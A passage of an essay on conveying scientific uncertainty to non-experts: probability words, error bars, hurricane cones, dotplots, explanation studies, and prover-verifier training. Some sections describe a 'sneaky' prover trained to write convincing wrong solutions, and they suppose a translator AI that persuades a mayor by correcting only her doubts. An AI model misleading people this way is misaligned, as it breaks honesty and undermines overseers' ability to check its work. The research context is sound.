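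A sentence can also be vague about the event. Budescu and colleagues found that people read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. They suggest that vagueness about the event may affect how people read the probability, although the two events also differ in other ways. A translator can reduce the risk of misreading by replacing "a serious flood is likely" with "water is likely (70–75%) to reach the school door".

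### Two kinds of error bar

Graphs avoid the ambiguity of words but have their own problems. The most familiar way to show uncertainty on a graph is an error bar, a line through an average that shows a range of values. Scientists use the same bar for two very different quantities, the standard deviation and the standard error.

Suppose researchers grow a new variety of wheat in 100 fields, and the average yield is 8 tonnes per hectare. The standard deviation describes how much individual fields differ. If it is 1 tonne and yields follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of fields yield between 6 and 10 tonnes per hectare. The standard error describes how precisely the researchers know the average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of fields, here 1/√100, or 0.1 tonnes. The researchers can be fairly confident that the true average lies between 7.8 and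 8.2 tonnes. If they planted 10,000 fields, the standard error would fall to 0.01 tonnes, but the standard deviation would stay at about 1 tonne, because fields would differ as much as before.

A farmer with one field needs the wide range, since his harvest could easily be 6.5 tonnes. An agriculture minister estimating the national harvest needs the narrow one, because good and bad fields will largely cancel out. If the farmer sees a graph whose error bars show the narrow range, he may think 8 tonnes is nearly guaranteed.

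In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) measured the effect of this choice. They asked people recruited online to imagine competing to slide a boulder furthest across the ice for a prize of 250 Ice Dollars. Players could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, against 100 metres for the standard one. The standard deviation was about 15 metres for both, so renting raised the chance of winning only from 50 to 57 per cent, an increase worth 17.5 Ice Dollars on average.

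Some players saw a graph with 95 per cent confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Others saw 95 per cent prediction intervals, which extend 1.96 standard deviations and show where individual slides are likely to land. Both graphs came from the same 1,000 simulated slides of each boulder. These were the average answers when the caption described only the interval on the graph:

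| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Willingness to pay (Ice Dollars) | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The scale of the graph explains about half of the difference. The standard error was about half a metre, so the confidence intervals fitted on an axis from 99 to 105 metres, and the 4-metre gap between the boulders took up two-thirds of it. The prediction intervals needed an axis from 70 to 130 metres, on which the same gap took up a fifteenth. In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues drew the confidence intervals on the longer axis. People offered 70 Ice Dollars on average, compared with 88 for confidence intervals on the shorter axis and 52 for prediction intervals.

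The second experiment also included a much better boulder, which won 76 per cent of the time. On average, people who saw confidence intervals on the short axis rated its chance of winning only 3 percentage points higher than others had rated the weaker boulder's. With prediction intervals, the difference was 10 points, and the estimates for the better boulder were roughly accurate. A health official choosing between two treatments from such graphs would find it hard to tell a small benefit from a large one if the graphs showed confidence intervals.

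Adding the missing information to the caption reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. When the text described both kinds of interval, people who saw confidence intervals on the graph still offered 72 Ice Dollars, compared with 54 for those who saw prediction intervals. A translator therefore can't rely on a caption to correct the impression the graph gives.

In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three more randomised experiments and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. A minister's scientific adviser may therefore pass the error on instead of catching it.

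Smaller design choices also matter, though less. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) compared four ways of drawing uncertainty, each with and without a mark for the average. Adding the mark slightly biased people's estimates of an effect and their decisions. Kale and colleagues warn that when a graph emphasises averages, readers may overlook the uncertainty and treat the distance between two marks as the size of the effect.

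### The hurricane cone

Maps can mislead in similar ways. When a hurricane approaches the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone showing the probable path of the storm's centre. Forecasters base the cone's width on the errors in their past forecasts. These errors are larger for later days, so the cone widens with distance from the storm. Forecasters have traditionally sized the cone so that the centre stays inside it about two times in three.

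The cone on a hurricane forecast map shows where the storm's centre will probably go, and it widens because forecasters are less sure of the position further ahead. Many people read the cone as a picture of the storm itself and think the widening means that the hurricane will grow. Others treat the edge of the cone as the edge of the danger, although wind, rain and flooding reach far beyond the storm's centre, and the centre itself leaves the cone fairly often. A family living just outside the line may therefore stay at home when it should leave.

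Some versions of the map also have a line down the middle of the cone, which attracts too much attention. In August 2004, the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards the Tampa Bay area. The storm turned and came ashore further south, near Punta Gorda. The landfall was well inside the cone, but it surprised many residents who had been watching the line.

### Quantile dotplots and the bus experiment

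Some displays are less prone to such errors. A quantile dotplot shows a probability distribution as a small number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. If a forecast of a bus's arrival time has 50 dots along a timeline, each dot represents a 2 per cent chance. A rider who plans to reach the stop in eight minutes can count the dots to the left of the eight-minute mark. If there are four, the chance that the bus will already have left is about 8 per cent.

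A smooth curve contains the same information, but the rider would have to judge what fraction of the area under it lies to the left of the mark. Most people find it easier to count a few dots. The mayor could use a dotplot in the same way. If her forecast showed the river's peak level as 20 dots, and six were at or above the school door, she would know that the chance of water reaching the door was about 30 per cent.

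*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment in which 408 people used a simulated bus app to decide when to go to the stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute waiting at the stop. The coins counted towards a cash bonus. Each person made up to 40 decisions with one type of uncertainty display and saw after each decision whether they had caught the bus.

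The researchers scored each decision by its expected payoff as a percentage of the best possible one. This distinguishes good choices from lucky ones, because someone who leaves far too late can still catch a delayed bus. People with the 50-dot display reached about 97 per cent of the best possible payoff, around 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about 4 points lower than in the group without uncertainty information.

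Sentences were less reliable. Some people saw a time and the probability that the bus would arrive then or later, which was 60, 85 or 99 per cent depending on the group. The 60 and 99 per cent versions worked nearly as well as a plot with 20 dots. The 85 per cent version was hardly better than giving no uncertainty, though Fernandes and colleagues don't conclude that 85 per cent is always a bad choice. They suggest that a sentence with one probability is hard to adapt to different stakes, since a rider on the way to an important meeting needs a safer time than one on the way to a casual lunch. A dotplot lets both riders choose their own level of risk, so the designer needs to know less about their stakes.

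The experiment also tested cumulative plots, in which the height of the curve at each time shows the chance of still catching the bus. These did almost as well as the 50-dot plots, and better than ordinary probability curves and interval bars, which people often think are simpler. Earlier research had suggested that the public would struggle with cumulative plots.

For a non-expert decision maker, the main weakness of this evidence is that the riders could practise. Decisions made with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment, as people learned from missing buses and wasting time. A mayor may have to decide only once or twice in her career whether to close a school because of flooding. People did relatively well with dotplots from the start, but the full benefit may depend on practice she won't get.

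Dotplots are also bad at showing rare disasters. With 20 dots, each dot stands for a 5 per cent chance, so a 1 per cent chance that a dam will fail may not appear. A reader deciding whether to evacuate a valley needs that probability more than any other, so the translator would have to state it separately. A reader's stakes therefore still partly determine whether she will miss anything important in a dotplot.

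### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some advisers leave uncertainty out on purpose. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* explains that experts and journalists have long assumed that revealing uncertainty confuses audiences and undermines trust. If they were right, a translator would have to choose between being honest and being believed.

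van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the assumption in five experiments. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes the main finding for uncertainty expressed in numbers: people became less confident in the figure itself but did not lose trust in its source. The first effect is desirable, since a reader should rely less on a less certain number. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, cite a growing body of research that points the same way, although they thought it unclear how far the findings applied in the COVID-19 pandemic, when so many figures were uncertain.

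Leaving uncertainty out also has risks. Van der Bles told the Nuffield Foundation that people may react badly if they feel misled by estimates reported as absolutes. If a translator tells the mayor that the river will peak at 4.2 metres and it peaks at 4.6, she will probably think the forecast was wrong. If the translator had said "between 3.6 and 4.8 metres", the peak would have fallen within the forecast range, and she would have more reason to trust the next forecast.

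These experiments don't settle how people react when a machine states its own uncertainty. A more basic problem with machines is that the stated uncertainty may be lost before it reaches the reader. Belem and colleagues found that language models often make a finding sound more certain when they paraphrase it. If a solver calculates a probability of 0.7 and the translator writes "likely", a later rewrite may change this to "will". A simple precaution is to have an ordinary program copy the number from the solver's file into the final text, so that the reader sees it even if the wording changes.

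The number also has to be reliable. A solver is well calibrated if the events to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time. Developers can test this by comparing past forecasts with what happened, without knowing anything about readers. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that readers will be well informed. If the solver assigns a flood a probability of 0.95 and the translator reports it as "very likely", a typical reader in the 2009 experiment would have taken that to mean about 0.86.

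### Display rules as fixed instructions

No one could have predicted these errors from the science alone. In the boulder game, both graphs were correct, and a perfect reasoner who knew the number of slides could have converted one into the other. A solver that checked its graphs against the simulated slides would have found no mistake. Researchers found the problem only when they asked people how likely they were to win and compared the answers with the true probability.

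People can also misuse accurate information in ways that designers don't foresee. The real bus app shows how late each bus is running, and Fernandes and colleagues initially kept this feature in their version. In early tests, some riders took the delay as a sign of the forecast's uncertainty, although the predicted times already accounted for it. The researchers discovered this by asking riders to explain their choices, and they removed the feature.

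A defender of science-only AI can reply that people need to make these discoveries only once. After testing a display, they can write the result as a rule that a machine can follow without understanding why it works. For example, a program could always print a numerical range beside a probability word, use prediction intervals when the reader is deciding about a single case, and show the timing of an event as 50 dots. Such rules contain some information about people, but very little compared with what a language model learns from the internet. A developer could keep even this information out of the solver by putting the rules in a separate program that draws the graphs.

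This reply works well for results that always come in the same form, such as daily weather forecasts or bus arrival times. As with the drug facts box, people can also test and change the display without adjusting the solver.

Ho and colleagues point out that many organisations have official lists of probability words, but that the lists vary greatly and researchers have tested only a few of them. A machine that followed an untested list exactly would repeat the list's flaws in every report.

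Tested rules can also fail with different readers. British readers interpret the IPCC's phrases somewhat differently from its definitions, and Chinese readers' interpretations differ much more. A rule tested on American volunteers may not suit the farmers in India who now receive AI monsoon forecasts. The reader's task matters as well. Hofman and colleagues chose measures that suit someone concerned with a single outcome, and they note that policymakers may care more about the average across a large group. A program that always drew prediction intervals would not show such a policymaker clearly how well the average is known.

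Another difficulty is that new kinds of result may not resemble the forecasts in the bus experiment, which each had a single most likely time. A river below an ageing dam might have two likely levels, one if the dam holds and a much higher one if it fails. The experiment doesn't show whether a reader would understand two separate clusters of dots or would assume the river will settle somewhere between them. It also doesn't show how to display a disagreement between two simulations, or the chance that two bridges will flood together.

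A program could be instructed to stop when a result doesn't match any form on its list, since it can count the peaks in a distribution. But it couldn't tell from the distribution that the reader was unlike the people in the tests, so someone who knows the reader would have to notice that and arrange a new test. This need not cost much, since Hofman and colleagues paid 2,400 people 75 cents each for their first experiment, $1,800 in total. But recruiting people, running the test and analysing the answers takes time, and the mayor has to decide by Friday.

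## Explaining a result so that a non-expert can judge it

A well-drawn forecast shows the mayor how likely the river is to reach the school, but she still has to decide whether to believe it. An explanation might help her, but explanations can have different aims. Suppose the solver gives the school a 31 per cent chance of flooding. To help the mayor understand why, the translator might say that meltwater will reach the town at the same time as the spring rain. To help her know when to doubt the forecast, the translator might point out that the simulation assumes the sluice gate above the town is open. To help her act, the translator might advise closing the school if the gauge at the bridge passes 3.8 metres by Thursday noon.

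An explanation can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, the mayor could fully understand the melting snow without learning that the forecast depends on a gate that has been stuck shut since March. Most experiments on AI explanations have concerned doubt, testing whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong.

### Experiments with older systems

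Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people in early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions. In one of these experiments, people correctly classified 51 per cent of hotel reviews as genuine or fake when working alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone classified 87 per cent correctly.

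Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an LSAT answer.

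On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. For the beer reviews, people with the AI's help were right 89 per cent of the time without an explanation and 88 per cent with one. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there themselves.

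Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together still beat people alone but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73 per cent accurate at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81 per cent of the birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They classified 55 per cent of the reviews correctly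 alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a mayor who knows no hydrology will probably struggle to judge when to trust a flood forecast.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed a reason for these disappointing results. Someone who receives an answer from an AI can solve the problem herself, check the answer or accept it. Accepting it takes no effort. If checking the explanation is as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives her no new reason to check.

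Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, acting on a wrong answer causes a loss L, and checking the answer takes effort c, measured in the same units as L. Suppose also that a check always corrects a wrong answer. Checking is worthwhile if pL > c. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake causes a loss of 10, people should check only when the effort is less than 2. An explanation can reduce overreliance by making the answer easier to check, which lowers c.

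Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people were in trial runs. Some participants also saw a line showing the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

The line reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where following a line is much easier than searching for a path, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and worked less well than the line. In a small test with 15 people, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of 1 cent, as the formula predicts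 for a larger L.

The mazes were an unusually easy test for explanations, because every wrong answer contained a visible error, such as a line through a wall. A flood forecast based on a bad estimate of snow depth would show no such error, and its explanation could read as smoothly as that of a correct forecast.

### The verification account

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. It doesn't have to describe how the AI reached the answer. For example, a path through a maze would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the path afterwards.

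A useful explanation can be compared to a certificate in computer science. It can take a very long time to work out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two points joined by a line have the same colour. But anyone given such a colouring, which serves as the certificate, can check it by looking at each line once.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tests where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other tests they did not, and in the remaining three they did equally well without the explanation. This pattern supports the account, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the tests, and whether an explanation lets people verify an answer is partly a matter of judgement.

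The question also affects whether a person can use an explanation to verify the answer. A path to an exit proves that she can reach it, but not that it is the nearest exit. To verify that, she would need to see the shortest path to each of the other exits. If the AI's path goes through a wall, its argument is wrong, but the exit might still be reachable by another route.

The mayor's forecast is harder to verify than a solution to a maze because it is a probability. If the school stays dry, the 31 per cent may still have been right or wrong. She has to make her decision with only one forecast, but it would take a long series of them to show whether the probabilities were accurate.

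### Trials with language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects people who cannot easily check the answer. They showed high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different with the answer:

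| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and so did people who saw the arguments for and against. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54 to 47 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

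The trial also shows that a feeling of understanding can be misleading. In 83 per cent of cases, people said the argument for the answer helped them see how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model had written that argument after DeepSeek R1 had given its answer.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones. Adding explanations increased reliance overall but made this difference smaller, and people's decisions became no more accurate.

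Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37 to 50 per cent. Adding an explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 49 per cent, but made them more confident.

The same researchers had much better results with LSAT questions, where 60 per cent of the ChatGPT-5 answers they used were right. People who saw only the answers were right 48.5 per cent of the time, and people who also saw the model's explanations were right 72.5 per cent of the time. Explanations written by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5 per cent. This fits the verification account reasonably well, because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the answer, and people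 rated the model's explanations as clearer than the experts'. But each group had only 20 people, and even those who saw the model's explanations left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

More capable models may make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers, most of them language models, could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. Readers tended to do worse with the more accurate models, mainly because those models' wrong answers were more convincing. Training one small model on people's preferences had a similar effect. On school mathematics problems, readers saw the model's answer first and then its justification. Of the mistakes they missed at first, the share they caught after reading the justification fell from 72 to 60 per cent with this training. A model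 never trained on human approval would avoid the effect of preference training. However, the language-model readers' judgements agreed only moderately with those of 19 students.

Zhu and colleagues found that rewording a justification did not help unless it added new information. For mathematics, they had a model compare its answer with other attempts at the same problem and point out inconsistencies. A science-only AI could do this too, because comparing its own attempts requires no knowledge of the reader. Sunnie Kim and others found something similar in a 2025 experiment cited by Palod and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

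A larger review seems more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. In this review, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the comparison is exploratory and does not show that the explanations caused the difference.

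When explanations make people more accurate, it may be because they trust the AI more, not because they catch more of its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and people accept 70 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. Suppose also that they are always wrong when they reject a right answer, and find the right answer half the time when they reject a wrong one. They are then right 61 per cent of the time. If a persuasive explanation makes them accept 90 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 74 per cent, even though they now catch only 20 per cent of the AI's mistakes instead of 50 per cent.

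### A reader who cannot check at any price

The mayor cannot check the river simulation, however much time she has. In the formula, c is infinite, so checking is never worthwhile, even if a mistake would be disastrous. An explanation may still change how much she trusts the forecast, but she has no way to make that trust depend on whether the forecast is correct.

People in the trial by Palod and colleagues were in roughly this position when they said they could not solve a problem. In those cases they judged the answer correctly 47 per cent of the time without an explanation and between 51 and 59 per cent of the time with one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Explanations may have helped a little, but these people had studied science at school and might have recognised a faulty step. Fok and Weld stress that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise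 a solution.

A reader who cannot verify an answer can still decide sensibly whether to rely on it. In Fok and Weld's example, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. The person should follow the AI, and this remains a good decision even when the AI turns out to be wrong. They argue that researchers should judge reliance by the AI's expected performance. Many experiments on overreliance instead judge it by whether each answer turned out to be right.

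By this standard, the mayor mainly needs to know how accurate the solver has been on similar rivers, which can be stated in one line without explanation. But the mayor can't tell from a good record whether this forecast is one of the bad ones, and a solver that produces a new kind of result has no record.

The mayor can also ask a hydrologist to check the result. The explanation should then be written for the hydrologist and include the equations, the measurements and the places where different runs disagreed. A science-only AI could write this explanation without modelling lay readers, because it would use the language of the field. The mayor would need to know only whether the hydrologist had found a problem.

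The mayor can check some of the forecast's assumptions without a hydrologist. One phone call is enough to find out that the sluice gate is stuck shut. Such a check can show that the forecast rests on a false assumption, though it can't prove the forecast right. A simulation may have hundreds of assumptions, and a program could find the important ones by changing each in turn and rerunning the simulation. If shutting the gate raised the chance of a flood from 31 to 45 per cent, the assumption about the gate would rank among the most important. Choosing which of these a mayor can check would still require some knowledge of what mayors know.

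### Choosing examples for a learner

A translator could also teach the reader a rule that she can apply herself. Researchers in machine teaching study how a teacher who knows a rule can choose the examples that help a learner pick it up fastest. The best examples depend on what the learner already believes.

Suppose a gauge measures the river in whole metres from 1 to 10, and the school floods whenever the level is 5 or more. The translator wants to teach three people this rule by giving examples of levels at which the school floods or stays dry.

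Because the headteacher assumes that the school floods above some level and stays dry below it, she needs only two examples: the school is dry at 4 metres and floods at 5. An engineer knows that a relief channel opens when the river is very high, so she thinks the school may flood only within a certain range of levels. After the same two examples, she could still believe that the school is safe at 9 metres, so she needs a third example, that it floods at 10. A newcomer who assumes nothing about the pattern needs an example at each of the ten levels.

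The rule is the same for all three people, but one needs at least two examples, another three and another ten. If the translator mistook the engineer for someone like the headteacher, she might leave the pupils in the school at 9 metres. Giving everyone all ten examples would avoid this mistake, but isn't practical for a result with thousands of cases.

### Questions instead of prior knowledge

A teacher who doesn't know what a learner believes can ask. After the first two examples, the translator could ask each person what happens at 10 metres. The headteacher would say that the school floods. The engineer would say she isn't sure, and the translator would give her the missing example. The newcomer would also be unsure, and further questions would show which other levels he needed examples for. The translator would only need to know where the engineer's answers are missing or wrong, so it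 would not have to find out about the relief channel.

*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied this approach with machine learners. The teacher represents the examples differently from the learner and cannot fully observe what the learner has picked up, so it tests the learner, estimates its progress from the answers and chooses further examples accordingly. Liu and colleagues proved that a learner can progress faster with such a teacher than without a teacher choosing its examples. In *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022), the learner cannot reveal what kinds of rule it is considering, and the teacher concentrates on examples where its answers differ most from the learner's.

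These methods may not work as well with people. A program can answer thousands of questions, but the mayor might stop after five. People also guess, and a reader who guesses on three yes-or-no questions has a one in eight chance of getting them all right and appearing to understand.

Explaining a result through questions still requires a model of the reader, but her answers form that model, and it can be very small. Ten yes-or-no answers contain at most ten bits of information about her, and a simple program could mark them and delete them when the lesson ends. They show what she knows and some of what she misreads, but not her personality or how she reacts to bad news.

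Someone still has to write the questions. In the flood example, the translator can derive them from the rule by asking about each level in turn. Other misreadings, such as the one about the hurricane cone, are harder to anticipate from the science.

### A language model that models its user

Letting the reader ask questions only partly solves the problem. Each question reveals something about what she already knows, but the mayor might not think to ask about the road to the school, and someone who thinks the cone shows the hurricane growing has no reason to ask what it means.

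Been Kim and colleagues propose a more active approach in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They suggest that a language model should build a "mental model" of what its user knows, understands and may have got wrong during a conversation. It would use this to decide what to explain next, without waiting for her to ask. The user would in turn form a better idea of how the language model works.

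The model of the user can be implicit, as when the system retains her comment that she was unfamiliar with gravitational waves. An explicit model might be an organised record of what she has understood and what still confuses her. Kim and colleagues want to help people understand language models, but a translator could use the same method to explain a flood forecast.

This approach deliberately builds an audience model during the conversation, but it also depends on what the language model learned about people beforehand. If the mayor asks whether a "100-year flood" means that the town is safe for another century, a language model can probably recognise this common mistake, because many people have written about it. A system trained only on hydrology would have much less relevant information. It could learn about this particular mayor through conversation, but it would still need some prior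 knowledge of people, so the proposal suits a separate translator better than a science-only solver.

There is some evidence that conversation helps people check answers. In two of the five successful tests in Fok and Weld's review, people could interact with the explanation. But Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort and can reinforce people's biases.

A translator could also use a record of the mayor's misunderstandings to persuade her as well as to correct her, and she might not notice the difference. If the translator keeps a transcript, a hydrologist can compare what it told the mayor with the solver's file. The hydrologist should also look for what the translator left out, since it could mislead the mayor by correcting only the mistakes that made her doubt the forecast.

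## Training a machine to be understood

A hydrologist can check a forecast for the mayor only if she can follow the system's working, and she may not be able to. Developers can train a system to write its working so that readers can follow it, but the training has to include a person or another machine standing in for the reader. The choice between the two strongly affects what the system learns.

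### How training for correct answers reduces legibility

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a language model from the GPT-4 family without such a stand-in. They gave it school mathematics problems, such as working out a man's age from those of his daughter and her friend, and rewarded it only for correct final answers, not for clear working. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

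OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested how well people could judge in 45 seconds whether a solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many mistakes with the highly trained model's solutions as with those of a less trained one. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

The model's early solutions were readable because it had learned from human writing. Rewarding only correct answers did nothing to keep them readable, and they became obscure without anyone training the model to write that way. The same could happen to a science-only AI, which would have less human writing to learn from.

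### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve legibility with a game between two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. In most experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. In either role, it should write solutions that the verifier accepts. These should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the misleading role, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky".

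The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Together, the goals rule out a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game where the verifier commits to its strategy first, a stable outcome exists exactly when both goals are achievable. The proof assumes that a prover could produce any possible solution. Real networks can't, so the experiments only approximate the two goals.

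Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, including solutions from earlier rounds, and learns to give the right ones higher scores. The prover then trains against this verifier. Every problem has a known answer, so a program can check which solutions are right.

The prover's reward depends on the correctness of its answer and on how the verifier scores it relative to other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and their scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3 after subtracting the average. The rewards would be:

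| Verifier's score | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the misleading role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | 3 | −3 |
| 1 | Wrong | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The third row shows how the game can reduce accuracy. The helpful prover gets no more reward for a right answer with unconvincing working than for a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and misleading solutions soon differed in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

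In the first round, the misleading prover easily finds wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier's next round of training includes these solutions, so the same trick stops working. The prover then takes longer to find another, and its mistakes become subtler. Late in training, one problem was to calculate how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. The prover gave 3.25 gallons and rounded up to 4. The correct figure is 2.875, which rounds up to 3, but the rest of the solution was clear and orderly.

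To test whether people benefited, the researchers had 75 people judge solutions from different stages of training, collecting almost 16,000 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when they came from later rounds. By the last round, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before training, and many more of them were correct.

In an earlier pilot, people also seemed to become worse at spotting the misleading prover's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result may be unreliable because only ten people took part, and because they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgements.

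The game made the model's solutions more legible but improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracy as 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent without it. That loss might be acceptable for school arithmetic, but a health ministry probably would not accept it in a system that estimates drug doses.

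### A weaker machine as the reader

During this training, a verifier with limited ability stood in for the human reader, and no person rated the solutions. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggested that some safety techniques might work without human models if an independent algorithm replaced the people who give feedback. The prover-verifier game does roughly this for legibility. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped a small model also helped people.

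The size of the verifier matters. When its initial training used only a ten-thousandth as much computation as the prover's, the game became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the two models were the same size, the verifier never became harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. A developer would still need tests with people to know whether a given verifier was a good substitute for human readers.

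The experiment also doesn't show that the method works without information about people. Both models had learned from human text, including mathematical derivations, and the prover was instructed to help the user understand. A verifier that had never seen human writing might accept steps written in a notation that no person could read.

Even a good verifier covers only part of the audience model. It can represent a reader who gets lost in long calculations, but it can't represent what the mayor has at stake or whether she will mistake the hurricane cone for a picture of the storm.

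The game also needs problems with known answers, which nobody has for new science. A developer would have to train on solved problems and hope that the legibility carries over to new ones. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of school problems, so they could not test whether it does.

### Chess concepts and a student network

A study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, comes closer to the case of a science-only AI. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

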